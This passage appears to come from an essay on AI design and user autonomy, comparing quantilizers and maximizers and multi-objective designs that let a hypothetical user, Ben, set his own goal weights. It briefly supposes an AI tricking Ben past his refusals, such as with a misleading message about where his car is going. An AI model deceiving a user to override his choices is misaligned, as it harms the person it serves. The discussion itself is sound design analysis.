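A developer can fix this by removing the options Ben has refused before the algorithm compares the rest. A quantilizer never chooses an action that has zero probability in its baseline, so it would then never trick him, however high the trick scored. But removing those options would protect Ben just as well from a maximizer. The developer also has to recognize every version of the trick, including a misleading message about where the car is going.

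Some of the designs make it easier for people to set their own goals. Vamplew and colleagues would let the user choose among several targets. Gans shows that a model trained hard on one weighting of different aims, such as safety and style, tends to lose the replies that would suit someone with another weighting. He therefore recommends keeping a broad range of replies and applying preferences when the model is used, where practical. Ben could then ask for help that puts his independence ahead of a quick recovery. But the same control would let a developer choose the weights for him, so he also needs the right to set them.
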